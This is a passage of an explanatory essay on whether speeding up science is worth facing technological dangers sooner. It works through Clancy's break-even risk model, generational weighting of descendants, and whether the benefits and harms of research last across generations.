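# Benefits of technological progress across generations, weighed against existential risk

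## Weighing a year of progress against a year of added danger

Scientific and technological progress has made people richer and longer-lived, and economists who study innovation usually assume that more of it is better. It has also produced nuclear weapons and may soon produce engineered viruses. A policy that speeds up science as a whole therefore raises the question of whether getting the benefits sooner is worth facing the dangers sooner. Economists and philosophers who have tried to answer with numbers disagree widely, largely because they count different people over different spans of time.

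*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) starts from an imaginary philanthropist who pays to make scientific institutions work better. Matt Clancy, an economist who joined the funder Open Philanthropy in 2022 to run its innovation policy program, faced much the same problem. The money might go to randomized trials inside the government agencies that fund research, new kinds of research organization, or a group that replicates important new findings. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Clancy used made-up numbers to illustrate what happens if the funding works. Science runs 10% faster and is a year ahead after ten years. A cheap genetic-engineering tool, which anybody can put together from parts ordered online, then arrives in year nine instead of year ten. People get better medicine and higher incomes a year earlier, but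 they also spend one more year in a world where a small group can engineer a pandemic.

The outcome would be worse if a protective technology arrived in year ten regardless of the philanthropist's grants. Clancy's example is advanced AI, which company labs develop mostly outside academic science. Without the grants, the weapon would have arrived at the same time as the protection, so by bringing the weapon a year earlier, the grants would expose the world to a year of danger that it could have avoided entirely.

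Clancy agrees that funders can, to some extent, support safe science and leave the rest alone, and his employer does this in biosecurity and AI. But many of the most valuable reforms can't be targeted this way. A law that lets in more skilled immigrants helps research in general, and nobody can write it so that only harmless projects benefit. It is also hard to predict far ahead what a technology will lead to. Demand for video games paid for chips that do many calculations in parallel, and people put vast amounts of text on the web for their own reasons. Both were later used to build large language models.

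Technology has mostly been good for people. In an essay for his newsletter, *New Things Under the Sun*, Clancy suggests this is because inventors mostly make things that they or their customers want, and because frontier research takes large teams of specialists, which are hard to assemble in secret for a harmful purpose. The people trying to stop harmful inventions also get better tools as technology improves. But he fears that AI will let a disturbed individual do work that once needed a team. This is a conjecture, though forecasters in a 2022 tournament also expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to rise after 2030.

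### Acceleration, hazard and the time of perils

An acceleration here means a change that leaves science and technology one year ahead of where they would otherwise have been. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes such a shock as a leap forward in time, in which the world jumps to a later point on the path it was already following and continues from there. A one-year pause is the reverse. In Clancy's model, science stops for a year, which eventually lowers income growth for a year before it returns to its old rate. Income in every later year is then slightly lower than it would have been. A permanently faster growth rate would be a much larger change than a one-year lead, but people often switch between the two when arguing about progress.

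The hazard rate is the probability per year that an event, such as a death or a catastrophe, happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even a small hazard rate adds up over time. At a constant rate of 0.1%, the chance of avoiding the event is about 90% over a century and about 37% over a thousand years.

It matters a great deal what kind of harm the hazard would cause. Clancy's basic model uses ordinary added mortality, *d*. If *d* is 0.1%, each person has an extra one-in-a-thousand chance every year of dying in a man-made biological catastrophe, or about eight million expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. That would be horrific, but nearly everyone would survive, have children and keep the benefits of science. The break-even risk, *d\**, is the value of *d* at which the benefits and costs of a year of progress are equal.

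Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A 0.1% chance that everybody dies this year has the same expected death toll this year as a certainty that one person in a thousand dies, so someone who cares only about deaths among people now alive will consider the two about equally bad. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born, and someone who cares about the next ten thousand years will think that difference is nearly all that matters.

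The time of perils is a period in which technology has made mass destruction easier and protection has not yet caught up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit the astronomer Carl Sagan with a famous statement of the idea. Clancy uses the phrase only for biological dangers, and his time of perils begins when small groups become able to use synthetic biology to kill on a huge scale. He allows that the perils could go on indefinitely, although the name suggests that they will end. His added risk builds up with each year of exposure (a state risk), unlike a danger that arises once, when a new technology is introduced (a transition risk).

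### A common unit for income and years of life

Faster science raises incomes and lengthens lives, but in the bad case it also cuts lives short. To put these effects on one scale, Clancy uses his employer's method, in which utility, the economist's measure of how well someone's life is going, rises with the natural logarithm of income. A 1% raise then does the same amount of good at any income, and an extra dollar does a hundred times as much good for someone with a hundredth of the income. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, cites some evidence for this relationship from Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that one measure of self-reported well-being rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of income.

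A year of healthy life is worth 2 units on this scale. Raising one person's income by 1% for a year adds about 0.01 units, so saving one healthy year of life does as much good as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year. For a person alive and healthy in a year when income is *y*, Clancy writes utility as

u = 2 + ln(y / y₀)

where y₀ is today's income. A dead person gets zero. At today's income the formula gives 2, and at double today's income about 2.69. Income would have to rise more than sevenfold before the gain from being richer matched the 2 units that come from being alive at today's income in the first place. Log utility never stops rewarding growth, but the rewards are small next to a lost life.

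The value of 2 units for a healthy year is a judgment call. Open Philanthropy used 1 unit until 2021, when it doubled the figure after reviewing the evidence. Studies in rich countries tend to find that people value a year of life at 2.5 to 4 times their annual income. Estimates in poorer countries vary widely. One study in rural Bangladesh implied about 62% of annual income, while another in China implied about seven times annual income. A survey of poor families in Kenya and Ghana implied between 2.1 and 3.8. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that any choice seemed fairly arbitrary, and that they therefore preferred a visibly round number. Hickman, writing for the same funder four years later, describes a year of life as worth three years of doubled income, which is almost the same value (3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.08).

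If the true figure were 4, the income gains from science would count for half as much against the deaths. The health gains would count for just as much as before, because they and the deaths are both measured in years of life. The least certain number in the method therefore affects only one of the two benefits.

The formula also makes a year of a rich person's life worth more than a year of a poor person's, which Clancy calls an undesirable implication. He accepts it because everyone alive in a given period of his model has the same income, and because he discounts the future steeply enough that richer people born later never outweigh poorer people alive today. Plant (2022) observes in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework* that the framework in practice compares only two outcomes, income and years of life. The calculation therefore omits any other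 effects of science, such as those on people's freedom or on farm animals.

Most of the effects of a year of science lie in the future, so the calculation also requires a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later effects get less weight. One reason to discount is the belief that later people matter less. Clancy sees little ethical reason to believe this, and notes that Tom Davidson used a rate of only 0.2% on those grounds in a 2022 report on the social returns to productivity. The other reason, which Clancy adopts, is that later effects are less certain. He assumes a fixed chance each year that the world leaves its present "epistemic regime", in which past trends are still a guide to the future. A nuclear war or explosive economic growth could end this regime. If the chance were 1% a year (a figure for illustration only), an effect a hundred years away would keep about 37% of its weight,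 the probability that today's trends would still be informative by then. Clancy would count a harm to people in 2150 in full if it could be foreseen with certainty, whereas someone who thinks that later people matter less would still discount it. His shortcut assumes that a year more or less of science changes neither the chance of leaving the regime nor how well life goes afterwards. Clancy says that this assumption fails once the danger includes extinction.

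### From von Neumann to progress studies

The worry dates back at least to 1955, when the mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote *Can we survive technology?* for *Fortune* magazine. He argued that the industrial revolution had been tolerably safe because it always had more room to expand into, but that by the 1950s this room was running out. New technologies affected the whole earth, while political units had stayed the same size.

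Von Neumann thought it useless to ban dangerous inventions because the sciences are so intertwined that only a halt to all technological progress would work in the long run. He held that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs", and that military secrecy keeps them apart for perhaps five years. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, he argued, and if an authority strong enough to enforce it existed, that would be a sign that the world had already solved its international problems. In his closing lines, which appear in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he offered no recipe and named only the qualities people would need: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

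Clancy answers that a few years may be enough. If protection is coming soon, delaying a dangerous technology by even five years could be worth a lot, and von Neumann's own estimate allows for that. Clancy adds that nobody in his story proposes a ban, and that the philanthropist can spend the money on something else.

Others came to favor slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace this kind of environmentalist thinking back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report of the Club of Rome, an international think tank. They see the same thinking in the 2023 calls to pause AI development.

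By 2021 the argument had two camps. Progress studies is a loose community that wants to understand what causes science and growth in order to get more of both. Longtermists, many of them in the effective altruism movement, give great weight to the far future and therefore worry most about existential risk. Max Daniel (2021), in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, thought that the two agreed about most of the past, including how much good the Industrial Revolution did. They differ about the future, where the progress camp fears stagnation and longtermists are more afraid that people will mismanage progress. Jason Crawford (2021), a writer in the progress camp, compared humanity to the passengers in a car in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*. Both camps like the trip and would like to go faster if they can avoid a crash, though some other passengers want to slow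 down or even turn around. The longtermists want to improve the steering before anyone accelerates. Crawford thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to speed it up again. He asked whether, if faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, failing to speed up would itself be close to a global catastrophe.

In the comments under Daniel's post, Crawford said that the growth rate mattered, rather than a fixed number of years gained. Daniel replied that over 500 years, growth of 3% a year instead of 2% means about 21 doublings instead of 14, which leaves the world roughly a hundred times richer. That gain is enormous if civilization ends after 500 years. But if it lasts for billions of years, physical limits will end exponential growth early on, and even a tiny change in the chance of surviving that long outweighs any effect of a higher growth rate. This argument is hard to fault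 given his premises, but it requires giving full weight to people in the very distant future and having some confidence that present choices change their chances.

Crawford does not readily grant either. He wrote in the same thread that actual lives interest him more than potential ones. Some years later, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a discussion with Clara Collier, he reported a common reaction in his camp that nobody has any idea what the long-term future holds, let alone how to control it. Collier, an effective altruist but not a longtermist, mostly agreed about the distant future, but thought that technologies of the next few decades could be dangerous enough to justify concern. They also discussed whether progress is fragile, as Crawford's side believes, or will continue whatever anyone does. If it is robust, a pause delays it by about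 a year, but if it is fragile, the lost progress may never be recovered.

Whether to speed up progress depends largely on whom we count. A person who counts only people already alive, a parent thinking two generations ahead and a longtermist can accept the same forecasts and still disagree. The decision also depends on how long the benefits and harms last. A discovery may help every later generation, or somebody else might have made it five years later anyway, in which case the extra effort only brought it forward by five years. Harms last too, because people who die young do not have the children they would have had. Finally, it matters whether the danger could cause extinction. After a pandemic with survivors, later generations still inherit the science, so their gains must be weighed along with the deaths. After extinction, nobody inherits it, and the comparison must include a value for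 the whole human future.

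## How many generations are counted

The dangers of a year of research can arrive before most of its benefits. The people who bear the risk are then not quite the same people who benefit, so whether that year of research is worthwhile depends on how many generations one counts. Clancy shows this with a thought experiment simple enough to check by hand, about one family. His much larger model gives break-even risks of the same order of magnitude.

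### A parent, a child and a grandchild

A parent knows that their child will be born on the day the time of perils begins. From that day, everybody faces the added yearly risk of death *d*. The parent can't prevent the perils, but can delay them by a year by pausing science for one year.

If science goes ahead, the child spends one more year in danger and has an extra chance *d* of losing the utility of its whole life, *U*, so the expected loss is *dU*. A child who dies young also never becomes a parent. In the example, the family has one child per generation and every life is worth *U*, so a parent who also cares about the grandchild faces an expected loss of 2*dU*. The second *dU* comes from the chance that the grandchild never exists. The grandchild's own danger doesn't change, because the grandchild will live entirely within the time of perils whether that period starts this year or next.

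Science also benefits the family. Clancy assumes that the child gains nothing from this particular year of science, because research takes a long time to become products and those products take a long time to reach most of the world. (The child still benefits from earlier research, which the pause doesn't affect.) The grandchild is richer, which raises lifetime utility by a proportion *x*, and lives longer, which raises it by a proportion *y*. From here on, *y* means this health gain, not income as in the utility formula. The combined gain is (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*) − 1, which is almost exactly *x* + *y* because both numbers are so small.

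The year of science is worth having if

2dU < (x + y)U

and the parent is indifferent when

d\* = (x + y)/2

*U* cancels, so the parent needn't put a value on a whole life. But *x* depends on the value of extra income relative to extra years of life, so the parent still has to know that.

### How large the two gains are

Clancy assumes that a year of science makes people 0.25% richer in every later year. On his utility scale, this adds ln(1.0025), or about 0.0025 units, to the 2 units a healthy year is worth. Dividing 0.0025 by 2 gives *x* = 0.125%.

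The 0.25% is a judgment based on several figures. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year. Following the economist Charles Jones, Clancy attributes half of this growth to technology and the rest to changes that can't go on forever, such as longer schooling. He then estimates how much of technology's 1% would be lost if science stopped for a year. In a 1994 survey, research managers at large companies said that about a fifth of their projects depended on public research, and in 2018 about 26% of patents cited a scientific article. Patents that rely on science also tend to be worth more. Clancy settles on 30% as the share of technological progress that draws directly on science, and assumes that a one-year pause would eliminate half of it. He assumes that another 50% draws on science indirectly and would lose a fifth. The total loss is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2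 = 0.25, or a quarter of the 1% annual growth from technology, which is 0.25% of income.

He admits that the "half" is a bit arbitrary. He doesn't assume a total loss because inventors would carry on with the science they already had. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared innovation to fishing in a pond that science restocks. After one year without restocking, people can still fish, though they will run the stock down. Some older statistical work on manufacturing suggests that science plays a much larger role, in places accounting for as much as all of the productivity growth, but it covers 1953 to 1973 and uses dated methods, so he gives it little weight.

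The health gain starts from world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.338 years every year. Clancy credits science with 56% of the rise, or about 0.19 years of extra life for each year of research:

y = 72.8 / (72.8 − 0.56 × 0.338) − 1 ≈ 0.261%

The 56% is also based on the assumption that half of the improvement in health comes directly from science and half from economic growth. Science produces an eighth of growth in rich countries (0.25 of the 2 percentage points), which adds another 6 percentage points. Studies of deaths among small children attribute between 68% and 80% of the improvement to "technical progress", but he chose a lower figure because that label covers everything the researchers couldn't explain in other ways. One weakness is that he calculates the 56% for rich countries but applies it to life expectancy worldwide, where clean water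 and better food may matter more. If the true share were half as large, *y* would be 0.13%.

Clancy's own figures give *d\** = (0.125% + 0.261%)/2 = 0.193%, which he rounds to 0.2%. The grandchild's gain is worth about 103 days of healthy life, 33 of them from income and the rest from health. With an added risk of 0.1%, the child's expected loss is about 27 days, and the family loses the same again because the grandchild might never exist. The gain is nearly twice the combined loss at that risk, and equal to it at 0.193%.

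He thinks it unlikely that either gain is less than half or more than double his estimate, which would put *d\** between 0.1% and 0.4%. Changes to the less certain inputs mostly leave *d\** within that range. Halving the role of science in health gives 0.128%, and valuing a year of life at 4 units instead of 2 gives 0.162%.

### Further down the family line

A parent may care about great-grandchildren as well. Each further generation would lose another *dU* if the child died, because the whole line of descent ends there, and would gain another (*x* + *y*)*U* if the child lived. Clancy gives the break-even risk for two, three and four generations. The general formula below is not in his report, but it follows from the same arithmetic. If *N* is the number of generations counted, with the child as the first, the cost is *NdU* and the benefit is (*N* − 1)(*x* + *y*)*U*, so

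d\* = (x + y)(N − 1)/N

| Generations counted (*N*) | Last generation counted | Cost | Benefit | Break-even risk *d\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Child | *dU* | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Grandchild | 2*dU* | (*x* + *y*)*U* | 0.193% |
| 3 | Great-grandchild | 3*dU* | 2(*x* + *y*)*U* | 0.257% |
| 4 | Great-great-grandchild | 4*dU* | 3(*x* + *y*)*U* | 0.290% |
| No limit | None | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Approaches 0.386% |

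The break-even risk rises most over the first few generations counted. It is zero with one generation, half its maximum with two, and 0.347% with ten. A parent who looks two generations ahead and one who looks a hundred ahead disagree only about risks between roughly 0.19% and 0.38% a year.

Each added generation changes the balance by (*x* + *y* − *d*)*U*. If *d* is 0.3%, a parent who counts two, three or four generations should pause science, but each generation weakens the case for pausing, and at five the year of science becomes worth having. If *d* is 0.5%, it is never worth having, and each further generation strengthens the case against it. A longer horizon therefore favors progress only if *x* + *y* exceeds *d*. In this example, concern for distant descendants is a reason for caution only when the yearly danger is above 0.386%. The forecasts that Clancy uses for *d* are far lower,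 from about 0.002% to 0.04%. He adds that the benefits have to last. If they fade while the losses continue, looking further ahead can count against science.

### Caring less about each generation

Few people count their descendants equally up to some point and then stop caring. It is more natural to suppose that concern shrinks gradually. Clancy's example has no such weights, but they are easy to add. Give the child a weight of 1, the grandchild a weight *b* between 0 and 1, the next generation *b*², and so on forever. The cost of a year of science is then

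dU(1 + b + b² + …) = dU/(1 − b)

and the benefit, which starts with the grandchild, is

(x + y)U(b + b² + …) = (x + y)U × b/(1 − b)

Setting them equal gives *d\** = *b*(*x* + *y*). If concern halves with each generation, *d\** is 0.193%, the same as for a parent who counts two generations equally and ignores the rest, because the weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 2. In general, a parent whose weights add up to *W* gets the same answer as one who counts *W* generations in full, however the weight is spread among later generations.

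The formula also implies that science is worth supporting even if grandchildren count for little. With *d* at 0.04%, the top of the range of forecasts, the year of science is worth having as long as each generation counts for more than about a tenth as much as the one before it.

Halving has some basis in biology. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a study of how the risk of death makes people impatient, quotes the economist Arthur Robson's remark that offspring are "only half relatives". A parent passes on about half of their genes to a child and a quarter to a grandchild, so someone who cared about descendants in proportion to shared genes would use *b* = ½. Family size can also affect *b*. If each generation were three-quarters as large as the last, counting every descendant equally would mean *b* = ¾ and a break-even risk of 0.290%. Someone who cares about the average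 descendant's welfare, but not the number of descendants, would ignore the shrinkage. Growiec and Prettner's model allows for both attitudes and everything in between.

Most parents would deny that they love their children in proportion to the genes they share. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends a broader version, which he calls discounting for kinship. (Economists write 𝛿 for the rate at which they discount later people's welfare simply because it comes later.) Common-sense morality lets people favor their children and, less strongly, their grandchildren over strangers. Any family tie can justify this, including adoption. Mogensen suspects that morality requires a little of this favoritism and merely permits most of it. If so, a wide range of values for *b* is permissible.

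Mogensen does not think the weight we give our descendants can keep shrinking forever. Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose brief objections he answers, pointed out that we owe some concern even to strangers and shouldn't give our own descendants less than that. Discounting by 1.5% a year for 500 years would give our descendants about 1/1,710 of the weight we give ourselves. To be consistent with Parfit's point, we would then have to value one of us above 1,710 strangers alive now, which Mogensen finds excessive. He suggests that our descendants' weight should never fall below 1/500.

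If concern halves with each generation, it falls below that floor at the tenth, where the weight is 1/512. With the floor applied, the weights no longer add up to 2, because an endless line of descendants at 1/500 each has no finite total. The break-even risk therefore climbs back towards 0.386%, but very slowly. Even to reach 0.257%, the parent would have to count about 500 generations, or well over ten thousand years. A model built on recent growth rates shouldn't be trusted for that long, so the floor can be left out in practice.

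Parfit also objected that family ties make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harms, so discounting for kinship can't apply to such harms. Mogensen disagrees, because most people think it far worse to divert a runaway trolley onto one's own child than onto a stranger. Their disagreement hardly matters in the family example, because the person who might be killed is the child, who has full weight anyway. The later losses are lives that never begin, and it is doubtful that these are harms to anyone.

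### What the example takes for granted

The break-even risk of zero for a single generation follows entirely from the premise that the benefits skip the child. On that premise, a parent who cares only about the child should pause science however small the danger. If the child instead received a fraction *f* of the benefits that the grandchild gets, the break-even risk for one generation would be *f*(*x* + *y*), which is above zero for any positive *f*.

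The premise is also too strong, even on Clancy's own figures. In his full model, the time of perils begins after 15 years and the benefits reach the average person in the world after 74. A child born as the perils begin would be 59 by then, with perhaps a fifth of life still to come. A fifth of the income gain alone gives a break-even risk of about 0.025%, more than ten times the lowest forecast of *d*. Much of the delay is the time new technology takes to spread to poorer countries. He estimates that science turns into technology after about 20 years in countries at the frontier, when the same child would be five. A parent in Boston who thought only about their own child could therefore want science to go ahead, while a parent in a poor country might have good reason to want the pause. Counting one generation can also favor speed if that generation gets the benefits while others bear the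 danger, as in Pitsuwan's model of overlapping generations that experiment with a risky technology.

The losses grow with the horizon because of the premise that a child's death also means the loss of every later descendant. That premise fits a family with one child and no chance of another better than it fits a society. Growiec and Prettner compare a selfish individual with the head of a large dynasty whose births balance its deaths. The individual discounts the future for the risk of dying. The head of the dynasty discounts it only for the risk of human extinction, because other people's children replace those who die. This assumes that the dynasty is too large to die out by bad luck, which is reasonable for a country but not for one couple.

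The example also makes a debatable moral assumption, that a grandchild who never exists is a loss equal to the death of a living child. Clancy questions this later in his report, and his more realistic model fixes the number of births each year, so only premature deaths count as losses. Without these inherited losses, a year of science is easier to justify at any horizon beyond the first generation.

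Giving every life the same value simplifies the calculation and barely changes the break-even risk. In Clancy's full model, people grow richer, and a year of a richer person's life has more utility. If incomes grow by 1% a year and generations are 30 years apart, a year of the grandchild's life is worth about 2.3 units instead of 2. This raises the value of both the life at stake and the extra years that science adds to it, while a 0.25% increase in income is still worth 0.0025 units. These changes nearly cancel, so the break-even risk moves from 0.193% to 0.198% for two generations and from 0.290% to 0.284% for four.

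It is harder to explain why a parent's concern should determine what a government or a philanthropist does. Family ties give me a reason to favor my grandchildren over my great-grandchildren, but no reason to favor your grandchildren over your great-grandchildren, since both are strangers to me. A society would then have no single *b* to use. Mogensen replies with a story in which two mothers each have a child who is drowning, alongside a stranger. They can save only two of the three, and only if they act together. Neither mother has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they clearly have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, he argues, everyone alive now can have a shared reason to care most about the next generation, our children, and less about each one after it. He is mainly concerned with climate policy, but he also mentions the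 regulation of dangerous biotechnologies.

The story is persuasive about the two mothers, but it is less clear whether it extends to eight billion people who have no common way of making decisions. Mogensen leaves open exactly who belongs to this "world community" and how its reasons arise from its members' reasons.

Even if the example works, it leaves out some people in a society. The parent weighs the danger to the child against the gains to the grandchild, but is also alive when the perils begin and could die in the same pandemic. So could every other adult, including those without children. If the parent's remaining years are worth half of *U*, the expected loss from the year of science rises from 2*dU* to 2.5*dU*, and the family's break-even risk falls from 0.193% to 0.154%.

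## Whether benefits and harms last

In the family example, a longer horizon raises the break-even risk only because every later generation receives the full gains from science. Clancy warns that fading gains could reverse this, but he doesn't calculate how much difference the fading would make, although the calculation needs only one more symbol.

### Benefits that shrink

Suppose that each generation after the grandchild keeps a fraction *r* of the gain that the generation before it had. The grandchild gains (*x* + *y*)*U*, the great-grandchild gains *r*(*x* + *y*)*U*, and so on. The cost is still *NdU*, because the family loses all *N* generations if the child dies. The break-even risk is then

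d\* = (x + y)(1 + r + r² + … + rᴺ⁻²)/N

Neither this formula nor the figures below are Clancy's. They are arithmetic on his estimates of *x* and *y*, which add up to 0.386%.

| Generations counted (*N*) | Gain lasts in full (*r* = 1) | Gain halves each generation (*r* = 0.5) | Only the grandchild gains (*r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193% | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 3 | 0.257% | 0.193% | 0.129% |
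| 4 | 0.290% | 0.169% | 0.097% |
| 10 | 0.347% | 0.077% | 0.039% |

All three columns start at 0.193% because the gain starts to fade only with the great-grandchild. If the gain then halves with each generation, the great-grandchild adds just enough to keep the break-even risk unchanged, and every later generation lowers it.

If *r* is below 1, the break-even risk falls toward zero as the parent counts more generations. The total benefit can't exceed (*x* + *y*)*U*/(1 − *r*), which is twice the grandchild's gain if *r* is 0.5, but the expected loss grows by *dU* with every generation. A parent who cared equally about all descendants forever would therefore pause science to avoid even the smallest danger.

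The break-even risk can take a very long time to fall. If each generation keeps nine-tenths of the previous generation's gain, the risk first rises to about 0.265% at five generations and is still 0.236% at ten. It reaches 0.039%, roughly the highest of the forecasts that Clancy uses for *d*, only after a hundred generations, or about 3,000 years. It reaches that level in 20 generations if the gain halves each time, and in ten if only the grandchild gains.

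If a parent also cares less about each later generation, counting it for a fraction *b* of the one before, the break-even risk becomes *d\** = (*x* + *y*)*b*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *br*), which is positive for any *b* between 0 and 1. When concern halves with each generation, the break-even risk is 0.129% if the gain also halves and 0.193% if the gain lasts. So for people who care mainly about their nearest descendants, fading benefits weaken the case for science by about a third but don't overturn it.

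### Deaths that do not reduce later births

Now suppose that the child's death leaves the size of later generations unchanged, because other people's children take the place of the descendants who never exist. The cost is then *dU* at any horizon, and

d\* = (x + y)(1 + r + r² + … + rᴺ⁻²)

This is *N* times the earlier figure. With ten generations and a gain that lasts in full, the break-even risk is about 3.5% a year. If the gain halves with each generation, the risk never exceeds 0.772%, and if only the grandchild gains, it stays at 0.386%. Counting more generations can't lower the break-even risk, because each one adds either a gain or nothing.

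There are four combinations:

| Benefits | Harms | Break-even risk as the horizon grows | What a very long horizon favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last in full | Pass to every later generation | Rises towards 0.386% | Science if *d* is below 0.386%, otherwise a pause |
| Fade | Pass to every later generation | Falls to zero in the end | A pause, however small the danger |
| Last in full | End with the people killed | Rises without limit | Science, however great the danger |
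| Fade | End with the people killed | Rises to at most (*x* + *y*)/(1 − *r*) | Science if *d* is below that ceiling, otherwise a pause |

These are extremes, and real harms probably fade too, at some rate of their own. Let each generation inherit a fraction *q* of the loss that the previous one suffered. If *q* and *r* are both below 1, the break-even risk for an unlimited horizon is

d\* = (x + y)(1 − q)/(1 − r)

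If harms and benefits fade equally fast, this figure is 0.386%, the same as if both lasted forever. If each generation inherits nine-tenths of the harm but only half of the benefit, it drops to 0.077%. With those fractions reversed, it rises to 1.93%. Someone who takes the long view therefore needs to know only whether the benefits of science outlast the harms, not whether the benefits last forever.

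### Reasons to expect a lasting lead

Ideas don't wear out. One hospital's use of a vaccine recipe doesn't stop other hospitals from using it, and people can still use it a century later.

On the usual assumptions, a year's growth in income also carries forward to later years. Clancy took this part of his model from the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who asked what the world would lose if all research and development stopped for a year. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States would eventually be about 2% poorer in every later year. The 0.25% he attributes to science carries forward in the same way. With logarithmic utility, it is worth as much to each later generation as to the first, so *r* is 1.

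Nobody has observed this permanence, however. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* describes the Jones and Summers calculation as a hypothetical thought experiment, and "every later year" is one of its assumptions.

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) points out that curing a child's blindness gives the child a better life, but also frees the parents' time and makes the child more productive as an adult. Those effects spread to other people, and then to the people they affect. He finds it plausible that extra resources at the start of the last two centuries would have compounded about as fast as the economies grew. In percentage terms, this matches Clancy's assumption, since an economy that starts 1% larger and grows at the same rate stays 1% larger.

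### Speeding up and changing direction

Beckstead divides the benefits of doing good into three kinds. Proximate benefits are the fairly short-run, predictable ones, such as the child's sight. Speeding up development moves the world faster along its existing path, while a trajectory change alters that path. His examples of the last kind include the rise of Christianity and the writing of the US Constitution, which could easily have turned out differently and which later generations found hard to undo. He thinks most inventions only speed up development. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so the world mainly gained some extra years of electric light from his invention.

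Speeding up science as a whole can have a lasting benefit even though the benefit of getting each invention early is temporary. An early light bulb stops making a difference once a rival inventor would have finished one. But if all of science is a year ahead, other inventions will by then be arriving a year early, and this continues for as long as there is something left to discover. The value of a grant that produces a single discovery is therefore a poor guide to the value of a reform that makes all of science faster.

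A lasting lead can still become less valuable if growth slows. Being a year ahead makes people 1% richer when incomes grow by 1% a year, but only 0.3% richer when they grow by 0.3%. Clancy cites Charles Jones for the possibility that we can rely on only 0.3% a year in the long run, if growth depends entirely on a growing population. Science's quarter share would then be worth 0.075% of income, and *x* would fall from 0.125% to about 0.04%. Clancy's model avoids this drop because it fixes the loss as a percentage when the missed year takes effect and carries that percentage forward. Whether that is right depends on why growth slows. If populations stop growing, the slowdown comes on the same date with or without the pause, and the percentage gap remains. But if growth slows because ideas run out, they run out first in the world without the pause, and the world with the pause catches up.

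In the extreme case, living standards stop rising altogether. When Beckstead sent the philosopher Nick Bostrom a draft of *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, an online essay from the same year, Bostrom defended the idea that the future divides fairly sharply into very good and very bad outcomes. He replied that many sufficiently good civilizations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track". If he is right, a head start is worth nothing once both worlds have reached that track. Suppose five generations gain in full and the rest gain nothing. If the loss from deaths continues through every generation counted, the break-even risk is 0.322% for a parent who counts six generations, 0.193% for ten and 0.039% for fifty.

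A lead might also close long before progress reaches any ceiling. In Clancy's model science keeps getting harder, so research spending has to grow just to keep income growing at a constant rate. A world that has skipped a year should therefore face slightly easier problems and make up some of the lost ground, but he assumes that growth returns to its old rate. Suppose, for illustration, that having 1% less knowledge makes knowledge grow at 1.01% a year instead of 1%. About 74% of the gap would remain after a 30-year generation. If knowledge grew at 1.03% instead, only about 41% would remain. Neither figure is an estimate, but they show that a small effect on growth can be enough to put *r* well below 1.

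Health gains are more likely to fade than income gains. In the more realistic of Clancy's two health models, survival improves with the logarithm of the years since 1800, and after several centuries everyone lives to 120. On that logarithmic scale, a year's delay matters half as much in 2400 as in 2100, because twice as many years have passed since 1800. Its effect falls by about a tenth over the first generation after 2100 and by somewhat less over each later one, but the gain in actual years of life shrinks faster as lifespans approach 120.

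The break-even risk stays above zero if only the health gains fade. If the income gain lasts in full while the health gain shrinks by a tenth each generation, the break-even risk over ten generations is 0.272%, even when the loss from deaths carries through every generation. Over longer horizons it approaches *x*, or 0.125%. That is still about three times the highest forecast, so one lasting benefit is enough to justify a year of science at the forecast risk.

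In Clancy's simpler model, by contrast, the health gain grows with time. Deaths fall more slowly for one year after a pause. Because he assumes that births keep falling as before, population growth is permanently lower, at 0.5967% a year instead of 0.6%. After a century the population is about 0.3% smaller as a result, and after three centuries about 1% smaller, which amounts to an *r* above 1. Clancy thinks the model probably overstates the effect of science, and it is hard to see why one missed year of research should lower population growth forever.

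Beckstead considered a much longer horizon. He puts the expected length of humanity's future at 10 billion years or more, based on a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if that happens, a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years of civilization, while people alive now could speed up progress by decades at best. *Speeding up development*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes a short version of this view to Todd (2017): where we end up matters more than how fast we get there.

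Beckstead argues that speed may still matter because moving faster could change the chance of survival. He imagines a 1% chance that major nuclear powers go to war within a century, a 1% chance that the war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If getting through the century in 99 years made such a war 1% less likely, the risk of extinction would fall by one in 100 million. That reduction is worth 100 expected years, compared with one year for the head start itself. He calls the calculation speculative and accepts that someone else might arrive at a loss of 100 years, but he thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out.

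### Evidence from research budgets

Economists have some evidence on how long the returns to research last, but it doesn't span generations. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined the research budgets of five large American agencies from 1947 to 2019. They found 257 significant changes in funding and set aside 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as stimulus spending in a recession. They then tracked the productivity of American businesses for up to 15 years after the remaining changes, controlling for earlier trends in productivity, research and the stock market.

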